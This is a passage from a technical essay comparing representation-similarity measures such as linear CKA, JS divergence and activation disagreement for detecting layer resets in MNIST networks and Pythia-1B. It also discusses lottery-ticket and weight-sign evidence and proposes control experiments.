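The small excess implies a weak correlation within the groups. With complete separation, the overall Spearman correlation is $0.75+0.25r$, where $r$ is the average correlation within the two groups, taken as positive when more disagreement goes with lower accuracy. The observed 0.776 therefore gives $r\approx0.10$. The Kendall figure gives a within-group tau of about 0.07, which is consistent because tau is usually about two-thirds of Spearman's correlation when both are small. If the re-randomised networks contribute nothing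 because their accuracies are noise around 10%, the correlation among the re-initialised networks would be about 0.2. Disagreement might therefore help only a little in predicting how much accuracy a network loses when a layer is re-initialised.

There are two reasons to be careful with this reading. The published figures are averages over layers, so incomplete separation in some layers and a stronger relation inside the groups in others could produce the same average. The chart of disagreement against accuracy also includes a third condition, in which the fresh weights take the signs of the starting ones, and the researchers do not say whether the correlations include it. If they do, the benchmark becomes 0.89 and 0.67, the values for three equal groups in perfect order, and the correlations for disagreement would fall well short of both. The close match with the two-group figures makes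 it more likely that the correlations cover only the two resets.

Anyone repeating the test can avoid the problem by also calculating the correlation within each kind of reset, which is why the code above stores the kind with each result.

### The result for linear CKA

According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, linear CKA can also tell a re-initialised layer from a re-randomised one, but it predicts less well than the other two data-based measures, with lower correlations and a higher regression error. The text gives the direction of these differences but no coefficients for linear CKA or JS divergence.

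Disagreement's correlation is only 0.026 above the level of pure separation, so a score could lose its relation to accuracy inside the groups and still have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. A clearly lower result could mean that the groups' scores overlap. If one network in ten from each group had a score typical of the other group, and scores were still unrelated to accuracy inside the groups, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.60 and Kendall's tau to 0.40. A lower result could also mean that the score orders networks the wrong way round inside the groups, so that layers more similar to the original go with slightly lower accuracy. If the separation were perfect, a complete reversal would lower Spearman's correlation to 0.5 and Kendall's tau almost to zero.

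Overlap seems the more likely explanation, because linear CKA often gives high scores to random layers. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) provides some evidence of this for the first layer. It compared the first layers of networks during training with random ones. Under CKA, they were similar to the network's own starting layer, but also to random layers that had played no part in training. According to the paper, the similarity to the network's own starting layer should be only marginally higher.

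No earlier layer can alter the first layer's input, so comparing a trained first layer with a random one is the same as resetting it. For FC1, the two resets leave accuracies of 57% and 10%. If CKA behaves on the MNIST networks as it did in that study, its scores for the two resets could be close, and FC1 would be the layer where linear CKA has the most trouble separating them. This is plausible but not established, because the study used other networks and did not measure accuracy after a reset.

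With 10,000 test images, the chance score for these layers is at most about 0.05, so having too few inputs does not explain the weaker result.

The regression error depends on how tightly the scores cluster as well as on their order. A measure that gave one constant value to all re-initialised copies of a layer and another to all re-randomised copies would have an error of about 7 points at FC1 and between 2.5 and 5.3 elsewhere, which is the spread of accuracy within the groups. A measure whose scores varied a lot within each group could have a much larger error, even if the groups never overlapped and the rank correlations stayed at 0.75 and 0.50. For linear CKA, the lower correlations are therefore more informative than the higher error.

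### An earlier and apparently opposite verdict

Chatterji and colleagues listed CKA among the measures that fail to distinguish critical layers, because similarity declined "gradually rather than abruptly" when they reset a critical part of their ResNet18.

Chatterji and colleagues reset weights only to their values from the start or an earlier stage of training, never to newly drawn values. They wanted a score that separates critical parts from robust ones under the same kind of reset. Mason-Williams and colleagues wanted a score that separates two kinds of reset in the same layer, which a score can do without separating critical parts from robust ones.

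The correlations in the MNIST test cannot answer the earlier question. The researchers calculated those for $\alpha$ and activation disagreement layer by layer and then averaged them, so no correlation compares a re-initialised FC1 with a re-initialised FC4. That comparison matters for telling critical layers from robust ones, because FC1 is the only critical layer under re-initialisation. The 600 re-initialised networks could be used to check whether linear CKA is lower for FC1 than for the other five layers, and whether some threshold separates them. A common threshold may not exist, because a random layer's score depends on how the variance is distributed in the trained layer, which differs between layers.

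Chatterji and colleagues also set a demanding standard. A score that declines gradually can still put layers in the right order, but it has no obvious cutoff between critical and robust layers. Someone could use such a score to rank a network's layers by how much they matter, but could not rely on it to list the layers that are safe to reset.

Two other differences make the results hard to compare directly. ResNet18 has skip connections, which the MNIST networks lack. The earlier study also describes comparing the activation patterns of the two networks, whereas the MNIST test compares only the output of the reset layer. Similarity in later layers depends on both the reset and how those layers process the changed output.

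### Larger models

The researchers could run both resets on only one large model, Pythia-1B. They reset each of 64 weight matrices once in each way and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next token in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The intact model was right 47.7% of the time.

| Part of the model | Re-initialised | Re-randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, input weights (QKV) | 42.2% | 41.6% |
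| Attention, output weights | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Feed-forward, first layer | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Feed-forward, second layer | 41.1% | 41.0% |

The large difference between the resets on MNIST has almost disappeared. The performance gap is at most one percentage point, and for every part of the model it is smaller than the standard error of either average, though Mason-Williams and colleagues describe the two conditions' effects on performance as meaningfully different. The standard errors mostly reflect differences between matrices, so comparing the resets matrix by matrix might still reveal a small, consistent advantage for re-initialisation. With only one fresh draw per matrix, the evidence for such an advantage is weak.

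The likely reason is the one Zhang and colleagues gave for residual networks. Each part of Pythia adds its output to a running total that bypasses it, so the model can often tolerate a bad contribution from one part, whichever random weights produced it. The first feed-forward layers are the exception in the table. Resetting them lowers the result by about 15 points on average, but the loss is nearly the same under both resets.

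The test that disagreement passed on MNIST therefore cannot be repeated on Pythia. The difference between the two resets has almost no effect on accuracy there, so failing to detect it would not count against a measure. The paper reports no linear CKA results for Pythia, and no hidden-layer results for JS divergence or activation disagreement on any model beyond the MNIST networks. $\alpha$ did no better at this scale. None of the reset matrices had an $\alpha$ between 2 and 6, and the correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy was positive for some parts of the model and negative for others.

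Large models could still provide a good test of whether a measure separates robust layers from critical ones. The researchers re-randomised each layer ten times in several pretrained models, and the damage varied widely between layers of the same model. In a vision transformer with an original ImageNet accuracy of 79.1%, accuracy averaged 77.8% after they re-randomised the input weights of an attention layer, 52.8% after the first layer of a feed-forward block, and 0.1% after the layer that first converts the image into vectors. In ResNet34, which started at 73.3%, average accuracy fell to 2.5% when they re-randomised the first convolution in a block and to 36.4% when they re-randomised the second.

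Here the kind of reset is the same throughout, so a measure could not score well merely by detecting which reset a layer had received. It would have to give lower similarity to the layers whose resetting ruins the model. The researchers tried three data-based measures on one small architecture and leave the comparison of such measures to future work.

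## Why linear CKA can miss a damaging change

In the MNIST reset test, linear CKA tracked accuracy less well than JS divergence and activation disagreement. Three properties of the score could explain this. It ignores the order of the neurons, it gives most of its weight to a few high-variance directions in the data, and it may become worse at telling two random layers apart as layers get wider. Experiments support the first two explanations, but none isolates either effect in a reset hidden layer. The third is inferred from the theory of random networks and has not been tested directly.

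### Neuron order

Reordering or rotating a reset layer's neurons leaves linear CKA at 1 but can damage the network, because the next layer keeps weights that were trained for neurons in particular positions. Randomly shuffling 512 neurons leaves on average one in its original place, so the next layer multiplies almost every value by a weight meant for another neuron. Copy $B$ in the worked example was a small case of this, and both JS divergence and activation disagreement detected it.

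A real reset does more than shuffle neurons, so only experiments can show how much this blind spot matters in practice. The best evidence comes from the final outputs of the MNIST networks, which Mason-Williams and colleagues compared using JS distance and Procrustes distance. JS distance compares the outputs class by class. Procrustes distance rotates one output to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining difference, so it ignores rotation, as linear CKA does.

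Kornblith and colleagues show that both rotation-invariant measures, Procrustes distance and linear CKA, can be calculated from the cross-product $Y^\top X$. Its singular values give the strengths of the patterns that the two outputs share. Procrustes distance depends on the sum of these values, and linear CKA on the sum of their squares.

The table gives the average distance between the final outputs of the trained network and those of the same network after one reset.

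| Layer reset | JS distance, re-initialised | JS distance, re-randomised | Procrustes distance, re-initialised | Procrustes distance, re-randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC1 | 0.459 | 0.721 | 0.340 | 0.894 |
| FC2 | 0.272 | 0.712 | 0.087 | 0.806 |
| FC3 | 0.294 | 0.711 | 0.053 | 0.647 |
| FC4 | 0.308 | 0.711 | 0.051 | 0.466 |
| FC5 | 0.329 | 0.711 | 0.054 | 0.335 |
| FC6 | 0.383 | 0.711 | 0.061 | 0.221 |

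Re-randomising the last layer, FC6, lowers the network's accuracy by 86.8 points, with a Procrustes distance of 0.221. Re-initialising FC1 lowers accuracy by only 39.9 points, yet the Procrustes distance is larger, at 0.340. JS distance correctly ranks these two resets by accuracy loss.

Procrustes distance also falls steadily as the re-randomised layer gets closer to the output, although accuracy is about 10% after each of these resets. Later resets probably preserve more of the trained layers' grouping by digit, but the groups end up in the wrong output columns. The Procrustes calculation can rotate the groups back into place, but the network has no step that does this.

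Across all the resets, a linear fit on JS distance explains 97.7% of the variation in accuracy change, while a linear fit on Procrustes distance explains 63.5%. Their rank correlations with accuracy change are closer, at −0.869 and −0.809, so Procrustes distance is worse mainly at predicting the size of the damage.

This evidence is indirect. The researchers report Procrustes distance only for final outputs, where each column stands for a fixed class, so ignoring the columns' order is bound to discard useful information. How much this matters also depends on the architecture. When they re-randomised layers of ResNet34, JS distance again explained much more of the accuracy change than Procrustes distance, 96.5% against 72.2%. On the vision transformer the figures were almost equal, 86.6% and 85.8%, and Procrustes distance had the stronger rank correlation. It is not clear why the two models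 differ, since both have skip connections.

### Width

In a wide layer, the two kinds of reset may produce nearly the same Gram matrix. Ignoring neuron order would matter less if they arranged the inputs differently, because their Gram matrices would then differ too.

Both resets pass the inputs through random weights from the same distribution. Let $\mathbf h_i$ be the values that the layer receives for input $i$, let $\mathbf w_j$ be the random weights of neuron $j$, and let $\phi$ be the non-linear function. Leaving out the bias, the Gram matrix entry for inputs $i$ and $k$, divided by the number of neurons, is

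$$\frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\phi(\mathbf w_j^\top\mathbf h_i)\,\phi(\mathbf w_j^\top\mathbf h_k).$$

Each neuron has its own independent weights, so this is an average of $D$ independent numbers. The average approaches its expected value as $D$ grows, a step that *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) also relies on. The expected value depends on the two inputs and the starting distribution, but not on the particular weights drawn, so it is the same for both resets.

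Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, give formulas for this expected value. For ReLU neurons with normally distributed weights and inputs of length 1, it is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-t^2}+(\pi-\arccos t)\,t}{\pi},$$

where $t$ is the dot product of the two inputs. The formula gives 0 for opposite inputs, 0.32 for inputs at right angles and 1 for identical ones. A wide random layer thus keeps similar inputs similar, whichever weights it happens to have. According to a bound for ReLU networks in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022), the width needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so quadrupling the width halves the error. These results cover whole random networks, in which errors build up from layer to layer. A reset test has only one random layer.

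The same reasoning gives a rough figure for how similar the two reset outputs are. Call them $R$ for re-initialisation and $\tilde R$ for re-randomisation. If a neuron's values are roughly normal across random draws, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(R,\tilde R)\approx\frac{D}{D+d+1},$$

where $d$ is the effective number of directions in the expected Gram matrix after centring. Since linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centred Gram matrices, two matrices at a small angle to each other must also have similar cosines with any third. For a trained output $X$,

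$$\left|\mathrm{CKA}(X,R)-\mathrm{CKA}(X,\tilde R)\right|\le\sqrt{2\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{CKA}(R,\tilde R)\bigr)}.$$

With ten effective directions, the two formulas give these values:

| Neurons in the layer | Linear CKA between the two reset outputs | Largest possible difference between their scores |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| 2,048 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 8,192 | 0.999 | 0.05 |

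In a layer of 512 neurons, the re-initialised and re-randomised versions could differ by at most about 0.2 in their linear CKA with the trained layer, even if one left accuracy at 95% and the other at 10%. The actual difference could be much smaller.

The inequality holds for any two resets, but the figures in the table depend on several assumptions. The neurons' weights must be independent draws, as they are in the MNIST networks. The figures also assume that the weights start from a normal distribution. The MNIST networks use a uniform one, but this should make little difference because each neuron adds up hundreds of small terms. Finally, the effective number of directions must be small compared with the width.

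The most doubtful assumption is that the layer's starting weights are independent of its inputs. This is true for FC1, whose inputs are pixels, but the inputs to FC2 and later layers come from layers that trained alongside those starting weights and may have adapted to them. A square random matrix stretches some directions about twice as much as the average, so the lower layers could have learned to send useful information along those directions. A re-initialised layer could then keep a distinctive Gram matrix at any width, which may partly explain why linear CKA can separate the two resets at all.

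*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* compares the first layers of two ResNets whose weights the researchers had scrambled with different random noise. Linear CKA between them was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained ResNet and a fine-tuned copy of it. The example used only 20 images, so sample size could account for some of the similarity. When the researchers subtracted the part of each Gram matrix that was predictable from the pixels, the scores fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so much of the original similarity had come from the images themselves.

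In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared three versions of a convolutional network: one trained normally on CIFAR10, one trained to memorise random labels and one left untrained. Similarly, the early layers of the normal network had fairly high CKA scores with those of the other two, although their filters looked completely different. Kornblith and colleagues also report that CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as the networks get wider, and that this happens soonest in the early layers. None of these experiments compares re-initialisation with re-randomisation.

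A direct test would be to train the MNIST network at widths from 128 to 8,192, re-initialise and re-randomise each layer, and record the difference between the two average CKA scores. The scores should be computed with the unbiased estimator, so that width alone does not inflate them. If the argument is right, the difference for FC1 should at least halve each time the width quadruples. If the difference for FC2 to FC5 stayed the same, that would suggest that the lower layers had adapted to the starting weights.

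JS divergence and activation disagreement should not have this problem. A re-randomised neuron has no particular relation to the trained neuron in its position, however wide the layer is, whereas a re-initialised neuron has the weights that the trained neuron started with.

### Variance

Linear CKA weights directions by their variance, so those with the most variance can account for nearly all of the score. Suppose a layer has one direction with a variance of 100 and ten directions with a variance of 9 each. Deleting the ten weaker directions removes 47% of the variance, but linear CKA between the original and the damaged output is still 0.96. If the next layer used one weak direction to identify each of the ten digits, it could no longer tell them apart.

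Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran an experiment on a BERT model with 768 neurons per layer. They removed principal directions from a layer's output one at a time, starting with the weakest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They counted the damage as detectable once a measure's distance between the original and reduced outputs exceeded its average distance between networks trained from different random seeds.

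The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, where the classifier started at 80% accuracy and guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Directions removed before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA detected the damage only when about 23 of the 768 directions were left. The researchers conclude that it misses changes outside roughly the top ten directions. They trained a new classifier for every reduced output, whereas the layers after a reset layer cannot adapt, so losing the same directions could do more harm in a reset test.

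They then repeated the deletions on ten BERT models and correlated each measure with the loss of accuracy. Spearman's correlation was 0.870 for PWCCA, 0.860 for Procrustes distance and 0.751 for linear CKA. Linear CKA also had the lowest correlation of the three in a test on 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning and performed very differently on a set of misleading sentences. Its correlation there was 0.462, compared with 0.551 for Procrustes distance and 0.568 for PWCCA.

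A simplified case shows why Procrustes distance does better. If two layer outputs have the same directions but different strengths, the squared Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences in strength. Linear CKA instead depends on products of squared strengths, so a direction three times as strong as another counts 81 times as much. If both outputs have the same total variance, copy $A$ in the worked example, with a linear CKA of 0.94, has a squared Procrustes distance of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2.

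#### A few inputs can dominate

A strong direction may also come from a small number of inputs. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, investigated why linear CKA gives very high scores between long runs of consecutive layers in large image classifiers. They found that some images produced values along the first principal direction that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images shared simple visual features, which were blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in the same architecture trained from another seed.

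Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values removed the blocks of similar layers in all three networks examined. For one network, leaving out 1% was enough. The high scores therefore depended on a small minority of images. Other kernels were sensitive to the same images, but the linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks.

Linear CKA could miss a damaging reset when a few images account for most of the variance. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images produce outputs that all point in the same direction and are 20 times as long as the rest. That direction then carries about 80% of the variance. If the remaining 20% is spread evenly over 20 other directions, and a reset preserves the first direction but scrambles the others, linear CKA would be 0.997, although the layer would have lost nearly everything that distinguished the other 9,900 images from one another.

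Nguyen and colleagues found dominant images in networks that were large relative to their training data. It is unknown whether the MNIST networks have them, but recalculating the scores without the images that have the longest output vectors could show this.

#### Harmless changes can lower the score

The same weighting can make linear CKA fall when nothing important has changed. Davari and colleagues took a layer output, moved some of the inputs' values a distance $c$ in one direction and left the rest in place. They proved that as $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and altered outputs approaches

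$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar{\mathbf x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac1N\sum_i\lVert\mathbf x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt d.$$

Here $q$ is the share of inputs left in place, $\bar{\mathbf x}_S$ is their average, and $d$ is the effective number of directions in the original output. The limit takes this form because the shift eventually dominates the variance, so the score depends only on how well the original output separates the moved inputs from the others. The direction of the shift doesn't affect the limit. If the next layer's weights are at right angles to that direction, the shift doesn't change the network's answers.

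With 10,000 inputs and ten effective directions, moving the representation of just one typical input far enough would reduce linear CKA to about 0.0003. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that the distance has to be very large.

Researchers took the outputs of a convolutional network's last hidden layer and shifted those for one whole class of CIFAR10 images in a direction that kept the classes separate. Linear CKA between the original and shifted outputs fell almost to zero, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy.

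In another experiment, the researchers retrained a network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers while keeping its answers the same. Its accuracy was 85.9% at the start, 85.5% after training to make all its layers similar, and 85.4% after training to make them all dissimilar. They also produced a chart of scores in the shape of a Christmas tree with little loss of accuracy. In the network with similar layers, they found that training had pushed part of one class far from everything else, much as in their theorem.

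These manipulations were deliberate, and Davari and colleagues say that some of them may not arise in many applications. They do not show that a reset moves groups of inputs in this way, only that a low score does not prove damage. The BERT experiment shows that a high score does not rule it out.

### A kernel based on nearest neighbours

Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, try to reduce the influence of large distances. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), compares each input only with its $k$ nearest neighbours:

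$$K_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf x_j)-m_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\quad\text{if } \mathbf x_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } \mathbf x_i,$$

and zero otherwise. Here $d(\mathbf x_i,\mathbf x_j)$ is the distance between two inputs in the layer output, and $m_i$ is the distance from input $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The width $\sigma_i$ is set separately for each input so that every row of the matrix has the same total. An input with very large values therefore gets no more weight than any other. MKA then centres the rows and compares the two matrices in the same way as CKA.

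In an experiment based on one by Davari and colleagues, the researchers moved two clusters of points further and further apart. CKA fell as the distance increased, while MKA settled at a high value. MKA also had the best average rank for image models on ReSi, a benchmark of six tests for similarity measures, but ordinary CKA clearly did best for language models. A simpler variant that applies CKA only to nearest neighbours did as well as MKA on many tests, which suggests that much of MKA's benefit comes from ignoring distant pairs.

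MKA addresses only the problem of variance. It depends on the distances between inputs, and reordering or rotating the neurons does not change these, so MKA would give copy $B$ a perfect score. Those distances can be calculated from the Gram matrix, so MKA should also become worse at distinguishing the two kinds of reset as layers get wider. Because it uses only neighbours, it could miss a reset that left each group of images intact but moved the groups to places where the next layer no longer separated them.

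### Why ignore these differences at all?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a score must ignore neuron order to compare separately trained networks, because that order is arbitrary.

There is a similar case for giving strong directions more weight. Ding and colleagues suggest that differences in starting weights add noise mainly to weak directions, which CCA-based measures may weight too heavily. When they compared layers at different depths in ten BERT models, linear CKA tracked differences in classifier accuracy better than PWCCA, with Spearman correlations of 0.876 against 0.763 on one task and 0.905 against 0.829 on another. Procrustes distance was close behind linear CKA on both. The weighting that makes linear CKA miss the loss of weak directions thus also helps it match corresponding layers in different networks.

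Both arguments are about comparing separately trained networks. In a reset test, the neurons before and after the reset already correspond, so a measure that ignores their positions discards information directly relevant to the damage.

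## Choosing a measure that registers subnetworks

Mason-Williams and colleagues think data-based measures can track accuracy after a reset because these measures reflect which subnetworks a layer carries. They base this on an experiment on the signs of the weights, but a simpler explanation also fits the result. A few extra controls could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Active paths and winning tickets

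A path through a network starts at one input, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at one output. In a ReLU network, a path carries a signal only when every neuron on it is active. Leaving out the biases, the MNIST network's score for digit $k$ on an image $\mathbf x$ is

$$f_k(\mathbf x)=\sum_{p\,\to\,k} x_p\,A_p(\mathbf x)\,w_p^{(1)}w_p^{(2)}\cdots w_p^{(6)}.$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$ that end at output $k$. Here $x_p$ is the value of the path's starting pixel, and $w_p^{(l)}$ is the path's weight in layer $l$. $A_p(\mathbf x)$ is 1 if all five hidden neurons on the path are active and 0 otherwise. The network has about $2.8\times10^{17}$ paths. If an image activates half the neurons in each hidden layer, $A_p(\mathbf x)=1$ for one path in 32, and those paths are the subnetwork for that image.

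Resetting a layer replaces one weight on every path and can also open or close paths by switching neurons on or off. Activation disagreement counts these switches in the reset layer, but counts every neuron equally, even one whose outgoing weights are close to zero. Linear CKA is unaffected by reordering the neurons, so it can stay at 1 while an image's signal moves to different paths.

"Subnetwork" can also mean a fixed set of weights that the network uses for every input, as in the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. The hypothesis is that a large untrained network contains a sparse subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from the same starting weights. To find one, researchers train the network, remove the smallest weights (commonly 20% of those left), return the others to their starting values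 and repeat.

Training a subnetwork from its original untrained weights works on small networks but often fails on larger ones. Oh, Baik and Lee explain in *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) that the usual fixes either return the weights to values from slightly later in training or leave them as trained. The resulting subnetworks perform well, but they aren't winning tickets in the original sense because they don't start from untrained weights.

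Studies from 2026 give mixed results on how much the exact starting weights matter. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) found traces of the ticket before training in a very small network. The researchers looked for "near-codes", places where the signs of a group of weights were within one sign of a useful pattern. At the start, near-codes made up about 37% of all places in both tickets and random sparse networks. Among the places that later acquired a finished pattern, however, they were more common in tickets (69.3%) than in random networks (54.6%).

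*Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tests the hypothesis on networks that learn a probability distribution for each weight. Winning tickets did better than random ones overall. But on two standard image networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, tickets did about as well after the researchers redrew their starting weights or shuffled which weights each layer kept.

### Evidence on weight signs

Several studies suggest that the signs of a ticket's weights matter more than their magnitudes. In *Sign-In to the Lottery*, Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet while removing 90% of its weights, then retrained the remaining subnetwork from several new starting points. For one pruning method, the original accuracy was 74.7%. Retraining from the learned signs with random magnitudes gave 74.9%, while the learned magnitudes with random signs gave 70.9%, hardly better than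 the 70.6% from a fully random start. Two other pruning methods gave the same or nearly the same ordering.

Oh and colleagues went further and transferred the learned signs and the choice of weights to any randomly initialised network, which could then approach the full network's accuracy after training. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt by other researchers to normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations and depend more on the magnitudes of their parameters than on the signs.

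It is less clear how much of this sign information exists before training. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found in *Sign Lock-In* that most weights in a Transformer language model kept their starting signs throughout training. A weight can change sign only by crossing zero, which seldom happened. In models with about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, sign changes became rarer as size increased. By contrast, Gadhikar and colleagues found that about half the signs in their ResNet50 changed, as expected by chance.

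The two findings come from different architectures, and only Gadhikar and colleagues removed weights during training. Sakai and Ichikawa also expect more sign changes in small models trained with small batches and a constant learning rate. The MNIST networks are small, so it would be worth counting how many signs change before assuming that the starting signs survive.

Signs that persist through training may also carry no special information. If training moves most weights only a short distance, most signs stay the same, and so do most other features of the weights. Sakai and Ichikawa say they did not study how signs affect what a network computes.

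### The sign experiment

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the role of signs without any further training. They kept the magnitudes of the fresh weights in a re-randomised layer but gave each weight the sign of the starting weight in the same position. This hybrid layer was closer to the trained layer than the re-randomised one was, as measured by both activation disagreement and JS divergence. The network was also more accurate with the hybrid layer than with the re-randomised one.

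The researchers argue that the signs of the weights in a ReLU network essentially represent its pathways, or subnetworks. In their view, re-initialisation preserves accuracy because it restores the signs, and the subnetworks present at the start of training do not change dramatically by the end. They take the result as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis.

Part of their argument is that the starting weights and the fresh ones come from the same distribution, so the signs must be an important difference between them. But the fresh weights also have different magnitudes in every position. Sharing a distribution makes the two sets alike only on average, so it can't rule out a role for magnitudes.

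The hybrid layer is also much closer to the starting weights than the re-randomised layer is. Let $w$ be a starting weight and $u$ a fresh one, both drawn uniformly between $-a$ and $a$. The hybrid weight is $v=\operatorname{sign}(w)\,|u|$. All three have mean 0 and variance $a^2/3$, and the average magnitude of a uniform weight is $a/2$. The correlation between hybrid and starting weights is therefore

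$$\operatorname{corr}(w,v)=\frac{\mathbb E[wv]}{a^2/3}=\frac{\mathbb E|w|\;\mathbb E|u|}{a^2/3}=\frac{a^2/4}{a^2/3}=0.75.$$

For a re-randomised layer the correlation is zero. Copying the signs raises it to 0.75, and perhaps any change that brought the weights this close to their starting values would restore as much accuracy. (With normally distributed weights, the correlation would be $2/\pi$, or about 0.64.)

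A comparison that keeps the starting magnitudes and redraws the signs would be inconclusive, because the redrawn weights have zero correlation with the starting weights. Each product $wv$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The same imbalance affects the comparison by Gadhikar and colleagues, whose networks with learned signs began closer to the learned weights than those with learned magnitudes. This could explain some of the advantage of the networks with learned signs.

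### Separating signs from closeness

A better control has the same correlation of 0.75 but fewer matching signs. One way to build it is to flip the sign of every starting weight whose magnitude is below $a/2$. Half the weights are this small, so only half the signs still match, as in a re-randomised layer. These weights account for only $(1/2)^3=1/8$ of the sum of squares, so the correlation is $1-2\times\tfrac18=0.75$.

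Other versions fill in the picture:

| Version of the layer | Matching signs | Correlation with starting weights | Expected disagreement with the re-initialised layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting signs, fresh magnitudes | 100% | 0.75 | 23% |
| Keep a random three-quarters of the starting weights and redraw the rest | 87.5% | 0.75 | 23% |
| Flip every weight smaller than $a/2$ | 50% | 0.75 | 23% |
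| Starting signs, with each magnitude $\lvert w\rvert$ replaced by $a-\lvert w\rvert$ | 100% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Starting magnitudes, fresh signs | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Re-randomised | 50% | 0 | 50% |

In every version the weights remain uniform between $-a$ and $a$, so a difference in scale can't explain a difference in accuracy. If `w` holds the starting weights, `a` is their limit and `rng` is NumPy's random number generator, the first four versions are:

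```python
u = rng.uniform(-a, a, w.shape)
same_signs = np.sign(w) * np.abs(u)
mixture = np.where(rng.random(w.shape) < 0.75, w, u)
flipped = np.where(np.abs(w) < a / 2, -w, w)
reversed_sizes = np.sign(w) * (a - np.abs(w))
```

The last column of the table comes from the central limit theorem. Each neuron sums many weighted inputs, so its totals with the starting and altered weights are roughly jointly normal, with the same correlation $r$ as the weights. Two such totals fall on opposite sides of zero with probability $\arccos(r)/\pi$. This formula does not include the share of matching signs, so the three versions with a correlation of 0.75 should switch the same number of neurons on or off.

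Like the earlier estimate for wide layers, this calculation assumes that a layer's starting weights are independent of its inputs, which is certain only for FC1. The formula compares each version with the re-initialised layer but does not predict the network's accuracy, which has to be measured experimentally.

If the first three versions leave the network equally accurate, closeness to the starting weights is enough to explain the original result. If accuracy falls as fewer signs match, the signs matter independently of that closeness. One weakness of the flipped version is that it preserves the signs of all the large weights, and a defender of the subnetwork reading could say that these define the subnetwork. As a second check, the version with reversed magnitudes keeps every sign but lowers the correlation to 0.50. If only the signs matter, it should do as well as the hybrid layer.

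Even a clear effect of signs would not show that the layer contains a winning ticket, because a ticket is a subset of the layer's connections and the hybrid layer keeps them all. A more direct experiment would find a ticket by pruning and then compare two copies of the trained layer. One copy would have only the ticket's weights re-randomised, and the other would have an equal number of other weights re-randomised. Because pruning keeps large weights, the two changes would also need to be matched in total size. A measure that registers subnetworks should then show more damage in the first copy, provided that the network's accuracy also falls further with that copy.

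### Existing test beds

Mason-Williams and colleagues leave the choice of measure as an open problem. They call for test beds to identify measures that account for relationships between subnetworks and distinguish robust layers from critical ones. Existing benchmarks cover part of what such test beds would need to cover.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest benchmark, comparing 24 similarity measures across six tests, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, language and images. Two of the tests base similarity on predictions, so if two networks differ in accuracy or give different answers, their layer outputs should differ too. The other four base it on the design of the networks. For three of these, the researchers trained groups of networks on different proportions of random labels, with different misleading shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts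 of artificial variation in the inputs. A good measure should give higher similarity within a group than between groups. The last test checks whether a measure rates nearby layers of one network as more similar than distant ones.

The table shows linear CKA's results for one example from each field. The figures for accuracy, answers and layer distance are Spearman correlations, arranged so that higher is better. The others are areas under a precision–recall curve, where 1 means the measure separated the groups perfectly.

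| Test | GraphSAGE (graphs) | BERT (language) | ResNet18 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Difference in answers | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Variation in training inputs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Layer distance | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Linear CKA separated some groups perfectly but tracked differences in accuracy poorly, partly because the networks in the accuracy test differed only in their random seeds, so there was little difference to detect. Across all tests and models, it ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. No measure did well everywhere. The researchers recommend linear CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models. For image models they prefer Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in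 the two layer outputs.

These rankings are of limited use for a reset layer. ReSi mostly compares separately trained networks, and its 24 measures include neither activation disagreement nor JS divergence between hidden neurons. It uses only the last hidden layer, except in the test of layer distance. But the benchmark is designed to let others add tests, and the reset test would be a natural addition because it produces large differences in accuracy from a known cause.

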